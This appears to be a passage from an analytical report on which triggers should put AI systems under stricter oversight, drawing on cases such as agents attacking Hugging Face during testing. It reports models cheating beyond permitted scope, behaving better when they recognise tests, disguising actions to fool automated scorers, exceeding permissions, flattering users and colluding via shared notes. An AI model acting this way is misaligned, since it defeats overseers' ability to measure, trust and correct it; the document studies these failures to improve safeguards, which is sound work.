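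So propensity needs to be measured directly, and researchers have shown that this is possible. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, counts a run as cheating if the model goes beyond the task's permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly forbid. Its researchers did not tell any model to cheat. Another language model reads each run and marks violations, but it may miss some, so AISI treats the rates as lower bounds. Every leading model it tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Sol sometimes raised concerns about a forbidden action and then carried it out anyway. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions it treated as acceptable.

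The main threat to such measurements is that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model suspects a test in 95% of test runs and behaves perfectly in those, but cheats in 60% of the rest. Its measured cheating rate would be only 3% (0.05 × 0.6), although it would cheat in most of its real work if it never suspected a test there. The July agents knew they were being tested and misbehaved anyway, so recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour.

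Agents can also tamper with the records that testers rely on. METR found disguised actions in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records it examined, though every case it found was a small trial. The agents tried to fool the automated scorer but made little effort to disguise their written reasoning, which is a good reason for monitors to read the reasoning as well as the actions.

### When a rare failure matters more

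A model that rarely misbehaves can still be riskier than one that often does, if each of its failures does much more damage.

Suppose a company uses a weak model to sort customer emails. The model cheats in 60% of its runs, and each case costs £5 to fix, so the expected cost is £3 a run (0.6 × £5). A stronger model maintains the company's servers and cheats in only 1% of its runs, but each case costs £10,000 on average. The expected cost is £100 a run (0.01 × £10,000), about 33 times as much. The difference comes from what the company lets each model do, but the company lets the stronger model maintain the servers because it is capable enough to do so.

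The Decoder reports a similar warning from AISI that cheating could do more harm as models improve, even if the rate of cheating stays the same. Stronger models may find ways to cheat that are more damaging and harder to detect.

When many copies of an agent run, even rare behaviour is likely to appear in at least one of them. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. If each of 20,000 agents had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a place to share notes, the chance that at least one would do so would be 86% (1 − 0.9999^20,000). In a test of 100 copies, almost certainly none would have done so.

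The first failure also made others more likely. METR found that 533 agents had been reading the shared notes for at least four hours before the attack began, and that over 90% of them joined it. Some refused, and a few wrote that the others were acting unethically. A per-run failure rate treats runs as separate, so it would have poorly predicted how these agents behaved together. Testing 100 copies in contact with one another, and with one that had already gone wrong, would have been much more informative.

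A propensity trigger would therefore be dangerous if a low score could exempt a powerful model from safeguards. With a 5% limit on the cheating rate, the model that sorts emails would go into a stricter tier, but the one that runs the servers would not.

### Scoring the triggers

The Hugging Face break-in is only one case, and a trigger that would have warned of it may miss other failures. The next table adds six earlier cases. A "yes" means the trigger would have put the system in a stricter tier before the failure. The propensity column assumes the developer ran a broad set of behavioural tests.

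| Failure | Capability | Compute, 10^25 FLOP | Learning after release | Autonomy and access | Propensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Yes, but the safeguards are disputed | Yes, but EU duties may not apply before release | No | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o's flattery | No | Probably | No | No | Only with a test for flattery |
| GPT-4o's hostility after training on insecure code | No | Probably | No | No | Yes |
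| Composer's needless questions | No | Unknown | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| The customer-service agent's refund habit | No | Depends on the model | Yes | Yes, if it can pay refunds | Only in a long test |
| Waymo's two collisions with a towed pickup | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Epic's missed sepsis cases | No | No | No | No | No |

Autonomy and access catch three of the seven failures, the most of any trigger that a developer can apply without testing behaviour. Learning after release catches only two, but they include the refund habit, which developed too slowly for a short propensity test to find. Compute catches the large models however they fail. Capability does badly because most of these failures needed no dangerous ability. It would do better on a list limited to failures that could kill many people, which companies designed it to catch.

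None of the five triggers would have warned of the sepsis model's failure. The model didn't suit the hospitals that bought it, but it was small and frozen, only advised doctors, and had no bad tendencies in the usual sense.

Catching failures is only the first of the four tests:

| Trigger | Catches failures | Spares harmless systems | Works early | Hard to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Poor overall, better for the worst harms | Good: flags few models | Fair: needs a working model | Fair: models can underperform in tests |
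| Compute | Fair: large models only | Fair, but worse as more models cross the line | Good: before training | Poor: distillation and stored notes escape it |
| Learning after release | Fair: finds slow changes, misses internal models | Poor if memory counts, good if only weights count | Good: at the design stage | Poor if only weights count, fair if memory counts |
| Autonomy and access | Good | Unknown: many harmless agents have wide access | Good: at the design stage | Fair: approvals can be empty, and agents can exceed their permissions |
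| Propensity | Good if the tests are broad and long | Good for ordinary failures, unproven for rare ones | Fair: from training onward | Poor: models can recognise tests |
| Ability and tools together, as in OpenAI's rule | Poor overall, good for cases like July's | Good: flags only strong models with tools | Fair: during training | Fair: depends on an honest comparison with Sol |

These grades are judgments, and the column on harmless systems is the least certain. The access trigger caught three of the seven failures, or 43%. If 10% of all AI systems have that much access, the trigger did about four times as well as chance. If 40% do, it barely beat chance. Nobody publishes this share, and it is probably rising as companies connect more agents to their systems.

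Propensity and access triggers fail in different ways, which is a reason to use both. A model that hides its tendencies during a test still can't do much damage without permissions, and a company can check those permissions without the model's cooperation. An agent that gets around its permissions may already have shown in training that it tends to look for workarounds, as the prototype did in May and June.

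### Few cases, mostly told by the companies

Seven cases can't establish which trigger is best, and these weren't chosen at random. The hostile GPT-4o and the refund habit come from experiments. The other five became public because they affected customers, patients or other companies, or because a developer wrote about them. One more case of either kind could change the ranking of the triggers.

The propensity trigger benefits most from hindsight. OpenAI found the rise in misconduct by going back through millions of runs, after improving its monitors to recognise behaviour it already knew about. Other training runs may have shown the same rise without causing any incident. Suppose 20 of 100 training runs showed a similar rise and only one led to a break-in. Only one warning in 20 would have been right, and staff who had paused 19 harmless runs might have ignored the twentieth warning. METR's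 investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern, so it doesn't provide the real figures.

The investigation had other limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove non-public information from the published version, though METR believed that no important removal went unmentioned. The investigators could not run the prototype themselves, and they had to rely heavily on copies of Sol, one of the models under investigation, to read the records. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it had given the agents, which could have affected how far they went.

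The public might never have heard of the incident if the agents had stayed inside OpenAI. Hugging Face detected an intruder and announced it on July 16, and OpenAI connected the attack to its own models four days later. Only in the following weeks did Anthropic and Meta report that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. The public record therefore probably overrepresents failures with an outside victim, and it omits those that a company noticed and quietly fixed.

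*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to search users' responses to a model for problems that no test had anticipated, on the grounds that some appear only in real use. The method depends on users noticing that something is wrong. An automated test may have no such users, and the July agents worked for days before anyone at OpenAI understood what they were doing.
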